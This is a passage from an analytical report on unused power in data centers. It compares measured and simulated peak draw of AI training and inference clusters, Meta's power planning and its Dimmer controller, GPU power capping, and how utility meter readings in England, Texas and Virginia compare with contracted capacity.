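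A building that houses one large training run also has no lower-priority work to cut back when it needs to reduce power. Because the chips work in step, slowing a quarter of them would hold back the rest, so the operator would do better to slow all of them a little. That could still keep the building within its power limit, but the entire reduction would come from slowing the training run, whereas Microsoft's mixed rooms can get much of it from work that has copies elsewhere.

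The reported gains can't simply be added together. Flex and ordinary oversubscription use different kinds of headroom, and Zhang and colleagues say that an operator can combine them. But both rely on slowing some of the same work in an emergency, so a site that already counts on slowing that work for one has less left to slow for the other.

It is also hard to tell how much power these methods have already put to use across the industry. Each paper comes from the company that built the system. Wu and colleagues report that Facebook used Dynamo in all its data centers, but they report a gain in server numbers at only one. Zhang and colleagues say that "several" Microsoft data centers use Flex, but not how many data centers Microsoft has.

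More recent work suggests that the largest companies are still trying to get more out of their existing data centers. Li and colleagues describe how planners at Meta use daily measurements to keep refining the power budgets of older hardware. *Coach* (2025) reports that Microsoft's cloud servers remain underused, mainly in their processors, and proposes packing more virtual machines onto them based on the times of day when each is busy. That study concerns computing capacity, not electricity, but busier processors draw more power. If Microsoft fills its existing servers, it will use up some of the spare power on its circuits without adding racks.

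## Measurements from AI training and inference clusters

Training clusters should leave less power unused than mixed fleets because their chips reach peak power at the same time. Inference clusters should fall between the two because users' requests arrive at different moments. Measurements of AI clusters published between 2024 and 2026 show how large the difference is, but several of the most striking figures in these papers come from simulations, and the papers measure unused power against different limits.

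### Microsoft's training and inference clusters

For *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024) recorded the power draw of rows of servers every two seconds. The servers trained and ran large language models (LLMs) at a large cloud provider, presumably Microsoft, where most of the team worked. Training clusters peaked at 97% of their provisioned power and inference clusters at 79%, leaving 3% and 21% unused at peak.

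The difference comes from the timing of the servers' peaks, since individual servers peak at similar levels in both kinds of work. A GPU that receives a user's request first processes the whole prompt at once, which briefly raises its power draw to its TDP or beyond. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which takes longer and draws less power. Across an inference cluster, some servers are processing prompts while others are generating answers, so their peaks rarely coincide. In a training cluster, the GPUs work and pause at the same time. Patel and colleagues saw the draw of training clusters change by as much as 37.5% of provisioned power within two seconds, compared with 9% for inference.

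The formula that Google used for its own fleet turns these peaks into extra servers:

Training: 1 / 0.97 − 1 = 3%

Inference: 1 / 0.79 − 1 = 27%

Patel and colleagues proposed a control system, POLCA, that would let an operator go slightly further and add 30% more inference servers. The cluster's peak would then reach about 103% of its provisioned power (0.79 × 1.30), so POLCA would have to slow some GPUs at the busiest moments. The 97% and 79% figures are measurements, but the 30% comes from a simulation that used openly available models to imitate the real clusters' power patterns.

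Slow controls were the main obstacle to using this headroom. A cloud company that rents out GPUs inside virtual machines can't use the software on those machines to control the GPUs' power. It must use a separate management channel, which could take up to 40 seconds to lower a GPU's power, but the backup power supplies require a response within 10 seconds. An emergency brake worked in five seconds but nearly halted the GPUs.

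Operators that control the software on their own servers don't have this problem. Patel and colleagues found that such software could usually change a GPU's settings within a few milliseconds. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports that the change also takes far less than 40 seconds on NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs.

The 3% figure for training also depends on how much power planners had provisioned. Patel and colleagues tested a server with eight A100 GPUs, rated at 6,500 watts by its manufacturer, and it never drew more than 5,700. If planners had provisioned the full rating for such servers, even a training cluster would have had at least 12% headroom. The production clusters had less, so their planners had presumably provisioned closer to the servers' real peaks. Patel and colleagues recommend provisioning up to 800 watts less for each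 of these servers, which would fit about 14% more of them on the same supply.

### Estimates for whole sites

Two papers from 2026 measure the power draw of individual servers and use the results to simulate that of a whole facility. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) measured servers in Kestrel, a supercomputer at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. Each of Kestrel's AI servers has four H100 GPUs and two CPUs, with a combined TDP of 3,520 watts.

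In a stress test, the GPUs drew 696 of their rated 700 watts, but real jobs drew less. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image-generation model on 16 servers with a combined rating of 56 kW, the total draw varied between about 12 and 48 kW. They also cite an earlier study of training on H100 servers, in which a server peaked at 8.4 kW, 18% below its 10.2 kW rating.

Vercellino and colleagues then simulated a year at a site with 10 MW of such servers, using the power profiles they had measured and job records from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The site's draw peaked at 7.3 MW, or 73% of the rating, even when every server was in use. A simulated 1 MW inference site peaked at 80% of its rating.

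These results suggest that training leaves more headroom than inference, the opposite of what Patel and colleagues measured. One reason is that the simulated training site ran thousands of jobs a day instead of one large run. Many were fine-tuning jobs, which adjust a finished model using additional data. The fine-tuning benchmark gave each GPU only one text at a time and kept part of the working data in CPU memory, so the GPUs spent time waiting, which the owner of a large cluster would try hard to avoid. The two papers also measure headroom against different limits. Vercellino and colleagues compare the power draw with the chips' combined TDP, not with the power a planner had allotted.

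In the same simulation, the training site drew an average of 5.9 MW when 80% of its servers were in use on average, and 3.6 MW when 40% were. Its peak draw was 7.3 MW in both cases because every server was busy at some moments. A new load that never slows down would therefore have had 2.7 MW available in either case.

In *From Servers to Sites*, Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026) simulated inference in a hall of 240 servers with A100 GPUs. They combined measurements of servers running language models with a one-day record of requests to a Microsoft coding service. Including cooling, the hall's power peaked at 0.75 MW, compared with 1.19 MW if every server had drawn its nameplate power all day.

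The estimate for a single row of racks is much higher. By nameplate power, a row with a 600 kW limit has room for 23 racks of four servers, but 57 fit in the simulation, a gain of 148%. Part of this gain comes from using a higher nameplate figure. Fitting 23 racks in 600 kW implies about 6.5 kW per server, whereas the calculation for the whole hall implies 3.8 kW. At 3.8 kW, the row would have room for 39 racks by nameplate power, and the gain would be 46%.

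Wilkins and colleagues also shifted the record of requests by a random amount of time for each server, which makes the servers less likely to peak together. They acknowledge that fewer racks would fit if requests rose and fell together, as they often do in real services.

| Cluster | Highest draw | Limit used for comparison | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, Patel and colleagues | 97% | Provisioned power | Measured in production |
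| Inference, Patel and colleagues | 79% | Provisioned power | Measured in production |
| Training and fine-tuning, Vercellino and colleagues | 73% | Combined TDP of the chips | Simulated from measured jobs |
| Inference, Vercellino and colleagues | 80% | Combined TDP of the chips | Simulated from measured servers |
| Inference, Wilkins and colleagues | 63% | Nameplate power, with cooling | Simulated from measured servers |

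The 97% figure is the best guide in the table for a building that houses one large training run, because it comes from real clusters running large synchronized jobs. But it is also the oldest figure and covers only one cloud provider.

### How Meta planned a 150 MW cluster

Meta's cluster of 83,000 GB200 GPUs shows how a company can plan an AI site to leave little provisioned power unused. Ardestani and colleagues describe five buildings of around 30 MW each. Every building has four halls with three main switchboards per hall, for a total of 60. Meta first raised the computing allotment per switchboard from 2.5 to 2.7 MW, which increased the total from 150 to 162 MW, and then decided how much power each chip could use.

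The planners made that decision 6 to 12 months before the GPUs were generally available. They wanted the power limit per GPU that would give the whole cluster the highest training speed:

GPUs that fit = power available for computing / power budget per GPU

Cluster speed = GPUs that fit × speed of one GPU

The power budget per GPU covers more than the chip. It includes a share of the rack's other equipment and a share of the network:

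Power budget per GPU = 0.90 × (GPU power limit + share of rack equipment + share of network)

The de-rating factor of 0.90 lowers the budget by about a tenth because peaks rarely coincide. The formula printed in the paper divides by 0.90, which would raise the budget, but the worked example for a rack multiplies by roughly 0.90, which matches the explanation.

When each GPU is limited to 960 watts, the 49.2 kW rack budget is about 1,370 watts per GPU. The network connecting the GPUs adds 11.1 kW for every two racks, or about 150 watts per GPU. The site also has to power storage, ordinary servers and extra cooling equipment. Divided among 83,000 GPUs, the full 150 MW comes to about 1.8 kW per GPU, nearly twice the 960-watt limit.

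A higher power limit makes each GPU faster but leaves room for fewer of them. Meta simulated the main phase of training at several limits, and the table compares the results with running every GPU at its full 1,200 watts.

| GPU power limit | Power per GPU | Speed of each GPU | Speed of a cluster with the same total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 watts | −16.7% | −5% | +9% |
| 900 watts | −25% | −12% | +6% |

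Performance falls more slowly than power because a GPU spends part of its time waiting for data from its memory or from other GPUs, and extra power does little to shorten the wait. In Meta's tests, the GB200's memory was as fast at 1,000 watts as at 1,200, but 15% slower at 800. Large matrix multiplications, which make up much of the arithmetic in training, slow down sooner as power is reduced.

Meta chose a power limit of 960 watts per GPU, 80% of the GPU's TDP. Its planning figures show room for 86,000 GPUs at that limit or 74,000 at the full 1,200 watts, and the larger cluster would have about 11% more total training speed. Network switches and other constraints limited the actual cluster to about 83,000 GPUs. The 11% is a projection because Meta never built the alternative with fewer, faster GPUs.

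Lowering the chip's power limit by 20% reduced the rack power budget by only 12%, from 56.2 kW to just under 50 kW, because the processors, network cards and switches in the rack still needed power. An estimate of how many more GPUs would fit will therefore be too high unless it counts the power used by the whole rack.

### What Meta found after switching the cluster on

Once the GPUs were running, Meta could check its plan against measurements. The most readily available readings came from the racks' own power supplies, but they were too high. Ardestani and colleagues compared them with readings from an oscilloscope on a rack's input and from the panel meters. The 70th percentile of each minute's power supply readings matched the panel meters best, so the team used it as their measure of rack power.

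By this measure, the racks had room below their budgets until the limit reached 1,020 watts per GPU, so Meta settled on that figure. The extra 60 watts per GPU add up to about 5 MW across the cluster. Meta found this power partly by correcting its sensors, so an auditor who relied on the uncorrected rack readings would have underestimated the headroom.

The main switchboards also had capacity that planners had not allotted to any rack. It averaged about 160 kW per switchboard, or 9.6 MW across 60 switchboards, which is around 6% of the site's 150 MW. This doesn't include the difference between a rack's power budget and its actual draw.

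A single training run can't use all of the 9.6 MW. Its GPUs have to keep the same pace, so the switchboard with the least spare power sets the limit for every GPU. An average switchboard feeds almost 1,400 GPUs. On the 13% of switchboards with less than 50 kW to spare, that leaves about 36 watts or less per GPU, compared with a site average of around 100 watts. The panels closer to the racks had more room, averaging 26 kW below a limit of 197.5 kW, but GPUs can't draw that spare power when the switchboard above the panel is full.

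A separate, smaller job could use some of the 5% to 10% of power that this uneven layout leaves unused, but only if the operator could fit more racks near the switchboards with spare capacity.

Pauses in training leave little power for another job, because the dummy calculations that fill them can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU. These calculations slow the training by less than 3%.

### Dimmer

Meta built a controller called Dimmer to recover some of the stranded power. It lets GPUs use more power than would be safe if every circuit reached its peak at once, and slows them when a circuit nears its limit. Dimmer is meant to slow GPUs often as part of normal operation, whereas Facebook's earlier Dynamo system was mainly a safeguard.

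Dimmer averages the power readings from each panel and switchboard over seven seconds. When the average approaches 97% of the limit for that panel or switchboard, Dimmer gradually lowers the power limits of the GPUs it supplies. Dimmer can ignore shorter spikes because, according to Ardestani and colleagues, a main switchboard can carry 1.2 times its rated load for about 45 seconds and twice its rated load for about 30 seconds. Reading the meters usually takes around a second, and the servers then apply a new limit in less than a second.

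Because the GPUs in a training job work in step, Dimmer spreads power cuts evenly across them. A 1,000-GPU job that must cut 10 kW slows down less if every GPU uses 10 watts less than if 100 of them each use 100 watts less. When several jobs share a circuit, Dimmer slows the small ones first, because slowing even one GPU in a very large job would hold back tens of thousands of others.

In one test, Ardestani and colleagues lowered a circuit's limit by 22% and ran a demanding, high-priority job on some of its servers for a minute. Dimmer reduced the GPUs running less important jobs to their minimum power limit, which cut the average draw of those servers by about 7%. It kept them there for six minutes after the surge ended. If Dimmer fails, each server stops receiving signals from the controller and returns to a limit that is safe for the whole site.

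Meta estimates that Dimmer raised the cluster's total training speed by about 2%. Raising the limit to 1,020 watts had already added about 2%, and planning for more GPUs at lower power had added 10%. Most of the improvement came from decisions made before the hardware arrived. At a site planned this carefully, an operator who looks for unused power afterward can expect to find only a few percent.

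Ardestani and colleagues don't say how much power Meta has contracted from the utility for this site, so their figures show how closely Meta uses the capacity of its own equipment, but not whether there is a further gap between that capacity and the grid agreement.

### Freeing power by slowing the chips

An operator whose GPUs run at full power can create headroom by lowering their power limits. Capping 83,000 GB200s at 1,000 watts each, down from 1,200, would free 16.6 MW at the chips. Meta's simulation suggests that the existing job would slow by only 5%.

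Measurements on other chips point to a higher price. Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, trained and fine-tuned four language models on 8 to 32 H200 GPUs, with power limits from 200 to 700 watts per GPU. They work for Emerald AI, a company that sells software for adjusting data centers' power use, so they have a commercial interest in showing that training can tolerate cuts. They completed 131 runs covering 25 different jobs and calculated an index for each:

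Power flexibility index = share of power cut / share of speed lost

The index is the percentage cut in power divided by the percentage loss in speed, averaged over all the power limits tested. An index of 2 would mean that a 20% cut in power slows the job by 10%. Jobs scored from 1.10 to 2.67, so each lost proportionally less speed than power on average.

Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, had a median index of 1.27. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, had a median of 1.43 in pretraining, the long first phase of training, and 2.10 in fine-tuning. Because there were so few jobs, only the gap between dense models and mixture-of-experts fine-tuning was statistically clear.

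The likely cause, according to Colangelo and colleagues, is that a lower power limit slows the H200's arithmetic units but leaves its memory at almost full speed. Jobs that spend most of their time waiting for memory therefore lose little performance. In a smaller set of tests on H100s, the jobs ranked in nearly the same order.

Meta's projection for a cut from 1,200 to 1,000 watts corresponds to a ratio of 3.3 (16.7 / 5), higher than any index Colangelo and colleagues measured. The figures aren't fully comparable, because Meta simulated a modest cut on a newer chip and used the change in the power limit, whereas Colangelo and colleagues measured actual draw and included very deep cuts. Deeper cuts tend to lose more speed for each percent of power saved. Meta's ratio drops to 2.1 at 900 watts, and most of the H200 scores rose by about a tenth when Colangelo and colleagues left out the tests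 at 300 and 400 watts. Patel and colleagues measured a ratio of about 2.2 on A100s, where two of their models lost 10% of their speed when the server's peak power fell by 22%.

The exact ratio determines whether an operator gains anything by slowing GPUs to make room for more of them. Suppose GPUs use 70% of a rack's power, roughly as in Meta's design, and the operator cuts their power by 10%. Each rack then draws 7% less, so about 7.5% more racks fit. With the median index for dense models, each GPU loses about 7.9% of its speed, and the cluster runs at 99% of its original speed (0.921 × 1.075) even though the operator has bought more racks. With the index for mixture-of-experts fine-tuning, each GPU loses 4.8% and the cluster runs about 2% faster.

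Slowing one job to free power for a second could be worthwhile even if the first loses a lot of speed for the power it saves, because the second could start without a new grid request. But the measured runs lasted about half an hour on at most 32 GPUs, and Colangelo and colleagues counted only the GPUs' power. Nobody has published a comparable test on a run that uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks.

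At a site with many jobs, the operator can choose which ones to slow. Colangelo and colleagues simulated groups of 100 jobs that had to cut their combined power by 30%. Dividing the cut equally slowed the jobs more than an ideal division would have. In a realistic mix of jobs, giving larger cuts to those with higher estimated scores avoided 63% of that extra slowdown.

### More computing from the same power

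Replacing old chips with new ones can add more computing than any of these adjustments, and it doesn't require any unused power. Ardestani and colleagues compare two plans for the same 150 MW site:

| | H100 at 700 watts | GB200 at 960 watts |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs that fit | 108,000 | 86,000 |
| Speed per GPU, relative to an H100 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Speed of the whole cluster | 1 | 1.9 |

Ardestani and colleagues describe this as roughly double the performance for the same power. The chips alone account for somewhat less, because the GB200 plan uses the newer allotment of 2.7 MW per switchboard and the H100 plan uses the old 2.5 MW. Without that 8% advantage, the GB200 cluster would be about 1.8 times as fast. The number of H100s may also be too low. Dividing the power available for H100 racks by the 17.7 kW budget for each rack gives about 116,000 GPUs, not 108,000, and the paper doesn't explain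 the difference. With both corrections, the GB200 cluster would be about 1.65 times as fast. All these figures come from a planning exercise, and Meta did not build both clusters to compare them.

Even the lowest estimate far exceeds the few percent that Meta gained by adjusting limits in the finished cluster. The site's electricity use could stay almost the same during such an upgrade, so the upgrade might be hard to detect from utility meter readings.

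An upgrade on this scale requires buying tens of thousands of GPUs and rebuilding much of the hall around them. A GB200 rack has nearly three times the power budget of an H100 rack and needs liquid cooling. Meta's buildings are air-cooled and have no central liquid supply, so each GB200 rack has two extra racks beside it that use room air to cool the liquid. These cooling racks use about 3% of the power allotted to the servers.

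## Meter readings compared with contracted capacity

Google, Microsoft and Meta measured their power draw against limits inside their own buildings. A utility has the figures to compare a site's draw with the capacity in its grid contract. In published comparisons from England, Texas and Virginia, data centers drew less than half the power their contracts or approvals allowed. Much of the unused power is reserved for servers that haven't arrived, but how much can't be determined from meter readings alone.

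### Half-hourly readings from England

UK Power Networks runs the local electricity network in London and in the southeast and east of England. Its dataset of half-hourly readings, UK Power Networks' *Data Centre Demand Profiles*, covers nearly 100 data centers from January 2023 onward. Where a site has several meters, the company adds them together:

Utilization = total draw at the site's meters / total contracted capacity of those meters

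The company leaves out sites that stayed at 0% all year but includes new buildings with a few racks switched on. It publishes percentages but not megawatts, and it hides each site's name. Users can see the connection voltage and whether the building probably serves one company or several tenants.

In *Data dive*, the trade publication Computer Weekly analyzed the readings for 96 sites up to April 2026 and found that they used an average of just over 20% of their booked capacity. The 24 low-voltage sites, typically server rooms and small data centers, averaged 18%. The 12 sites with extra-high-voltage connections, which include the largest campuses, averaged 12%. If the overall average weights every site equally, the remaining 60 must have averaged about 22% or slightly more.

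An average that counts a server room and a large campus equally is a poor guide to total megawatts. The largest sites each have far more capacity and use the smallest share of it, so the share of all contracted power in use is probably below 20%. Nobody outside UK Power Networks can calculate that share without the contract sizes.

Adding up meters may also lower the result. If a site booked its full load on each of two cables, so that either could take over from the other, the total would count the same capacity twice and the site's use could never exceed 50% of that total. UK Power Networks doesn't say in its description of the data how many sites are connected this way.

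The 20% is also an average over time, so it doesn't show how close the sites came to their limits at their busiest. UK Power Networks used to publish each site's highest half-hourly reading in a separate dataset, which it has since archived. Anyone with access to the half-hourly readings can still find the peaks.

Computer Weekly attributes a sudden drop at the largest sites in September and October 2023 to new phases that raised the contracted figure before the servers arrived. This is plausible, although one of its example sites is in Slough, outside the region the article describes. It interprets spikes from late 2024 as the likely start of large training runs, and a jagged rise from November 2025 as training on newly installed Blackwell GPUs.

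Those last two explanations are inferences from grouped, anonymous data. With 12 sites in the highest-voltage group, one site going from 10% to 70% of its contracted capacity would raise the group's average by five percentage points. The rise would look the same whether the new load was training, inference or equipment tests.

### Texas data centers peak at about half of their approved power

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state. Butler (2025), in *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*, reports that the data centers connected by February 2025 had approval for 2,805 MW and their highest observed draw was 1,397 MW, or 49.8% of the approved power. Butler's slide shows 50.2%, which is the unused share. The figures exclude areas whose city-owned or cooperative utilities have not joined the state's competitive retail market.

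ERCOT used the same percentage to correct its forecasts. Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025) told ERCOT's board in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* that data centers due to open between 2022 and 2024 had drawn 49.8% of the power they requested. The exact match suggests that both presentations rely on the same calculation, so neither independently confirms the other.

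Vegas and colleagues proposed three adjustments to the forecasts that ERCOT receives from local network companies:

- Every new large load starts 180 days later than planned, because recent ones had been about 220 days late on average.
- A new data center counts for 49.8% of the power it requested.
- A load that has only a letter of support from an officer of the network company, and no signed contract, counts for 55.4%. That was the share of such load due in 2024 that was running by February 2025.

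A 100 MW data center with only a letter gets both reductions. ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) works through the sum:

100 MW × 0.554 × 0.498 = 27.6 MW

For that transmission plan, however, the state's regulator had ERCOT count loads with signed contracts at 100% of their contracted capacity, so ERCOT couldn't treat the unused half as spare in planning new lines.

The 49.8% comes from sites that had been open for at most about three years, and many were presumably still filling up. ERCOT has since changed its method for the official forecast. The network companies' figures for 2026 implied a peak of 367,790 MW by 2032, and ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gave the regulator two options. ERCOT could apply a new percentage based on how many planned computing loads had been connected, or count the projects that qualified for Batch Zero, its first joint study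 of large connection requests. The regulator chose Batch Zero in June (ERCOT, 2026). This decision affects which projects the forecast counts, but it doesn't change the meter readings from existing sites.

### Older Texas sites stop well short of their approvals

If slow filling were the only reason for the low readings, a site's peak would keep climbing toward its approved limit. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a 2026 forecasting paper by ERCOT and the consultancy DNV (Rosenberg, Goldberg et al.), examined how sites change with age, using meter readings from 54 sites from the time each first received power through August 2025. Thirteen of the sites were cryptocurrency mines, which are full of computers but are not data centers in the usual sense.

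Rosenberg and colleagues tracked each site's highest draw to date, as a share of its approved connection, at sites that had operated for at least four and a half years. It rose for the first year or two and then leveled off at an average of 40% to 50%. The average daily figure stayed at around 20% for the first 1,000 days and reached 30% by the end of the record, at about five and a half years. They define the daily figure by each day's peak, so the true average draw may be somewhat lower, although they also use the figure to estimate energy use.

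This is the best public evidence that part of the gap lasts. But a site with four and a half years of readings must have started by early 2021, so the result mostly describes sites built before the current generation of AI clusters. The mines also affect the averages. Butler notes that they often cut their draw on summer afternoons, when high demand makes power expensive, so their average is well below their peak.

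Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how long each site had power before it began real computing work. They judged by eye, from the meter readings, when that work began.

| Type of site | Number of sites | Median delay | Average delay | Delay exceeded by the slowest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, large technology companies | 6 | 0 days | 248 days | 800 days |
| Cloud, large technology companies | 28 | 88 days | 289 days | 1,042 days |
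| Colocation | 7 | 0 days | 19 days | 92 days |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 13 | 42 days | 141 days | 305 days |

Colocation companies rent out space and power in a shared building. The AI group is too small for firm conclusions, but its sites varied widely. At least half began work almost as soon as they had power, while one or two took around two years. During that time, their utilities would have recorded almost no use of their live connections.

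### Dominion Energy's contracts in Virginia

Dominion Energy serves the world's largest data center market, in northern Virginia. In a letter to the regional grid operator PJM, Blackwell (2026), who heads the utility's data center practice, puts the combined demand of its data centers at 4 GW when demand on the grid peaked in 2025. Its contracts with data center developers totaled 47 GW in July of that year, so demand was less than a tenth of the total. But most of those contracts don't yet let anyone draw power. Dominion signs three kinds:

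- **Engineering letters** covered 30.1 GW. A developer pays a $250,000 deposit for a study of the equipment its site would need, and it can walk away afterward.
- **Construction letters** covered 7.1 GW. Dominion reserves the capacity and starts building, and a developer that cancels must repay what Dominion has spent.
- **Electric service agreements** covered 9.8 GW. A customer needs one before Dominion will install a meter.

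Only the service agreements are comparable with contracted capacity elsewhere. The 4 GW peak was 41% of the capacity under those agreements. Blackwell's *Data Center Forecasting* (2025) allows a slightly different calculation. Billed demand in 2024 was 3,584 MW, or 44% of the 8,115 MW under service agreements. For 2025, he forecast demand of 4,149 MW against 8,885 MW under agreements, or 47%.

The 41% and 47% are both for 2025. The 41% is based on all the capacity in the signed agreements, but Blackwell's chart shows capacity under those agreements growing from 8,885 MW in 2025 to 9,815 MW in 2028, presumably because the contracts increase in steps. The 41% also uses demand at the time of the grid's peak, when some customers were below their own peaks.

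According to *Dominion Energy Secures Over 5GW of New Contracted Data Center Capacity* (Oladimeji, 2026), Dominion's contracted data center capacity grew by 11% between the end of 2025 and August 2026, from more than 48 GW. Such totals are a poor measure of the power available now because they include the engineering letters. In Blackwell's forecast, demand doesn't exceed even the connected part, the 9.8 GW already under service agreements, until 2035, and customers will have signed further agreements by then.

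Some of the gap was outside the customers' control. Dominion Energy (2025) told PJM that a shortage of transmission capacity in Loudoun County, the center of the Virginia market, had held down demand and would end in 2026. A site there could have had servers ready to run and a contract that covered them, but no way to receive the power.

### How the same sites can be at 90% and 40%

Norris argues that the common belief that data centers run near their maximum all year comes from confusing several measurements. He concludes from the limited data available that many run closer to 50% of their capacity. He quotes opposing figures, mostly around 90%, from policy researchers and investors, but points out that these are load factors, which measure a site's use against its own peak rather than its capacity.

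The difference has practical consequences for a utility. Norris gives the formula for a site's annual electricity use:

Annual use = capacity utilization × rated capacity × 8,760 hours

A 500 MW data center would use about 3.9 million megawatt-hours a year if it drew 90% of its capacity on average, and 2.2 million if it drew 50%. A planner who mistakenly used a load factor in the formula could overestimate the site's energy use by 80%.

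In *Beyond the Headlines*, Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy E3 also call load factors of 80% to 90% typical of data centers. The data center developer CloudHQ paid for the report and reviewed it before publication. CloudHQ has an interest in the figure because the report uses it to argue that data centers can help lower electricity rates by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more sales. The figure doesn't contradict Norris, because it isn't a share of capacity.

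Blackwell's slides contain both kinds of number. He puts the load factor of Dominion's data centers at approximately 90%, and the same customers' billed demand was 44% of their contracted capacity:

Average draw as a share of contract = 0.90 × 44% = 40%

The table sorts the published figures by what they compare.

| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bertolacini and colleagues | Average draw with peak draw | 80–90% |
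| Blackwell, Virginia | Average draw with peak draw | about 90% |
| Butler, Texas | Peak draw with approved power | 49.8% |
| Blackwell, Virginia, 2024 | Billed demand with contracted capacity | 44% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, Texas | Typical daily draw with approved power | 20–30% |
| Computer Weekly, England | Average draw with contracted capacity | just over 20% |

Norris defines capacity utilization as an average over the year, so his 50% isn't directly comparable to ERCOT's 49.8%, which was measured at peak. At a load factor of 90%, ERCOT's peak would mean an average of about 45%.

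Inconsistent terminology makes such mistakes easy. In another dataset, UK Power Networks uses "load factor" to mean draw divided by contracted capacity. Someone who compared that with E3's 80% to 90% might conclude that English data centers have far more erratic demand than American ones, when they may just have contracted for more capacity than they use.

Analysts also make mistakes when they convert energy into capacity. E3's *Load Growth Is Here to Stay but Are Data Centers* (2024) assumed a load factor of 86% for this conversion. For data centers that draw an average of 1,000 MW, that method gives 1,163 MW. This is a reasonable estimate of their peak, but their contracted capacity would be 2,500 MW if they used 40% of it on average, as data centers in Virginia do.

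Different denominators explain most, but not all, of the dispute. In the Texas sample, a daily draw of 30% and a peak of about 45% imply a load factor of roughly 67%, well below E3's range. The cryptocurrency mines could account for some of the gap. There is also disagreement about how steadily new sites will run. Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using ‘unrealistically high load factors’* summarizes an analysis by the consultancy Grid Strategies, which found that American utilities were assuming a load factor of 96%. John Wilson, a vice president at Grid Strategies, calls that unrealistic because even AI data centers have to stop for maintenance.

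The English figures remain unusually low even when average use is converted to peak use. If sites average 20% of their contracted capacity with a load factor of 85%, they peak at about 24%, roughly half the share in Texas or Virginia. One possible reason is that developers reserved power early. Computer Weekly reports that in 2023 they booked far more than they immediately needed, because servers with H100 GPUs took 36 to 52 weeks to arrive and new grid connections in parts of west London could take a decade.

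### A site that fills over three years

A meter can show a data center using less than half of its contracted capacity even when every server on the site is busy. When the data center opens a new phase, its contracted capacity goes up on a single day, but the servers arrive over months or years.

A hypothetical site has two halls, each with 50 MW of contracted capacity. The second hall opens a year after the first. Each fills at a steady pace over two years and, once full, draws 40 MW at peak because its planners left a 10 MW margin. All the servers work from the day they arrive.

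| Time since opening | Contracted capacity | Peak draw | Waiting for servers | Planners' margin | Peak draw / contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50 MW | 10 MW | 30 MW | 10 MW | 20% |
| 12 months, before the second hall opens | 50 MW | 20 MW | 20 MW | 10 MW | 40% |
| 12 months, after it opens | 100 MW | 20 MW | 60 MW | 20 MW | 20% |
| 18 months | 100 MW | 40 MW | 40 MW | 20 MW | 40% |
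| 24 months | 100 MW | 60 MW | 20 MW | 20 MW | 60% |
| 36 months | 100 MW | 80 MW | 0 MW | 20 MW | 80% |

The ratio halves when the second hall opens, although nothing has been switched off. Over the three years, the peak averages 43% of the contract. With a load factor of 90%, average draw is 39% of the contract, almost the same as in Virginia. The site never had an idle server, and its lasting headroom is 20 MW, although an average of 43% suggests 57 MW.

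The power in the "waiting for servers" column could still supply AI training. The incoming servers could be a training cluster, which the operator could run under its existing contract, although the work it displaced would need power elsewhere.

Real sites often fill more slowly. Blackwell gives fill times of three to five years for cloud companies and five to seven for colocation companies, which must find tenants first. Cryptocurrency miners take about a year.

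In a growing market, there are always many young sites, so ramp-up lowers the regional ratio year after year. If contracts grow at a steady rate and each site fills evenly to its full contract, the share in use is:

Share in use = (1 − e^(−gT)) / (gT)

Here T is the number of years a site takes to fill and g is the continuous growth rate, about 0.18 for growth of 20% a year. Dominion's billed demand grew at about that rate between 2019 and 2024. For a site that takes five years to fill, the formula gives 66%.

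Dominion's actual figure for 2024 was 44%, so slow ramp-up at that pace would account for only part of the gap. For the numbers to match, finished sites would have to peak at about two-thirds of their contracted capacity (44 / 66). This is a rough estimate, since contracts may have grown at a different rate from demand and the transmission shortage held some customers back. If contracts grew more slowly, ramp-up would account for less of the gap. At 10% growth a year, the formula gives 79%, and finished sites would peak at only 56% of their contracted capacity.

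### Telling an unbuilt hall from usable power

A utility's total for unused capacity does not distinguish between data halls that have not been built, halls waiting for servers, and full halls that draw less power than planned. Telling them apart requires four kinds of records in addition to the meter readings.

The contract's history shows when the capacity increased and by how much, so an analyst can tell whether the ratio of metered demand to contracted capacity fell because demand fell or because capacity rose. If the history isn't available, an analyst can look at the pattern of the readings. When the ratio suddenly halves and the same daily pattern continues at half its former height, the contracted capacity has probably doubled. The history also has to include any agreed schedule of increases, as Dominion's forecasts do.

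**The status of each hall** shows whether its equipment is live. ERCOT already sorts large loads in a similar way. Its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) reported 3.2 GW of load that had permission to switch on but wasn't operating in April 2026, and 5.9 GW that was fully operational. Both figures include large loads other than data centers. ERCOT counts each operational site at the highest draw it has ever reached, so neither total includes the power that a running site is allowed to draw but never has, which is where usable headroom would be.

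**An inventory of installed and ordered equipment** shows how much of the remaining power already has a use, but the operator of a leased building may not have this information. Rahkonen notes that many tenants have been reluctant to share the capacity data that European Union rules require, and without it the operator can't calculate how much of the installed equipment's power is in use.

**Readings from the switchboards in each hall** show where the unused power is. A meter at the site boundary gives the same reading for two half-used halls as for one full hall and one empty one. Together, the inventory and the switchboard readings would also reveal stranded power.

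An outside observer with only the meter readings and the current contract can still roughly sort sites by age. A site whose peak is rising steadily is probably still filling, so its spare capacity is likely to shrink. A site whose peak has stayed flat for several years at half its contracted capacity is more likely to have lasting spare capacity, like the older sites in Texas, although its owner may be reserving it for a building that hasn't been started.

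## What grid contracts and rules allow without a new request

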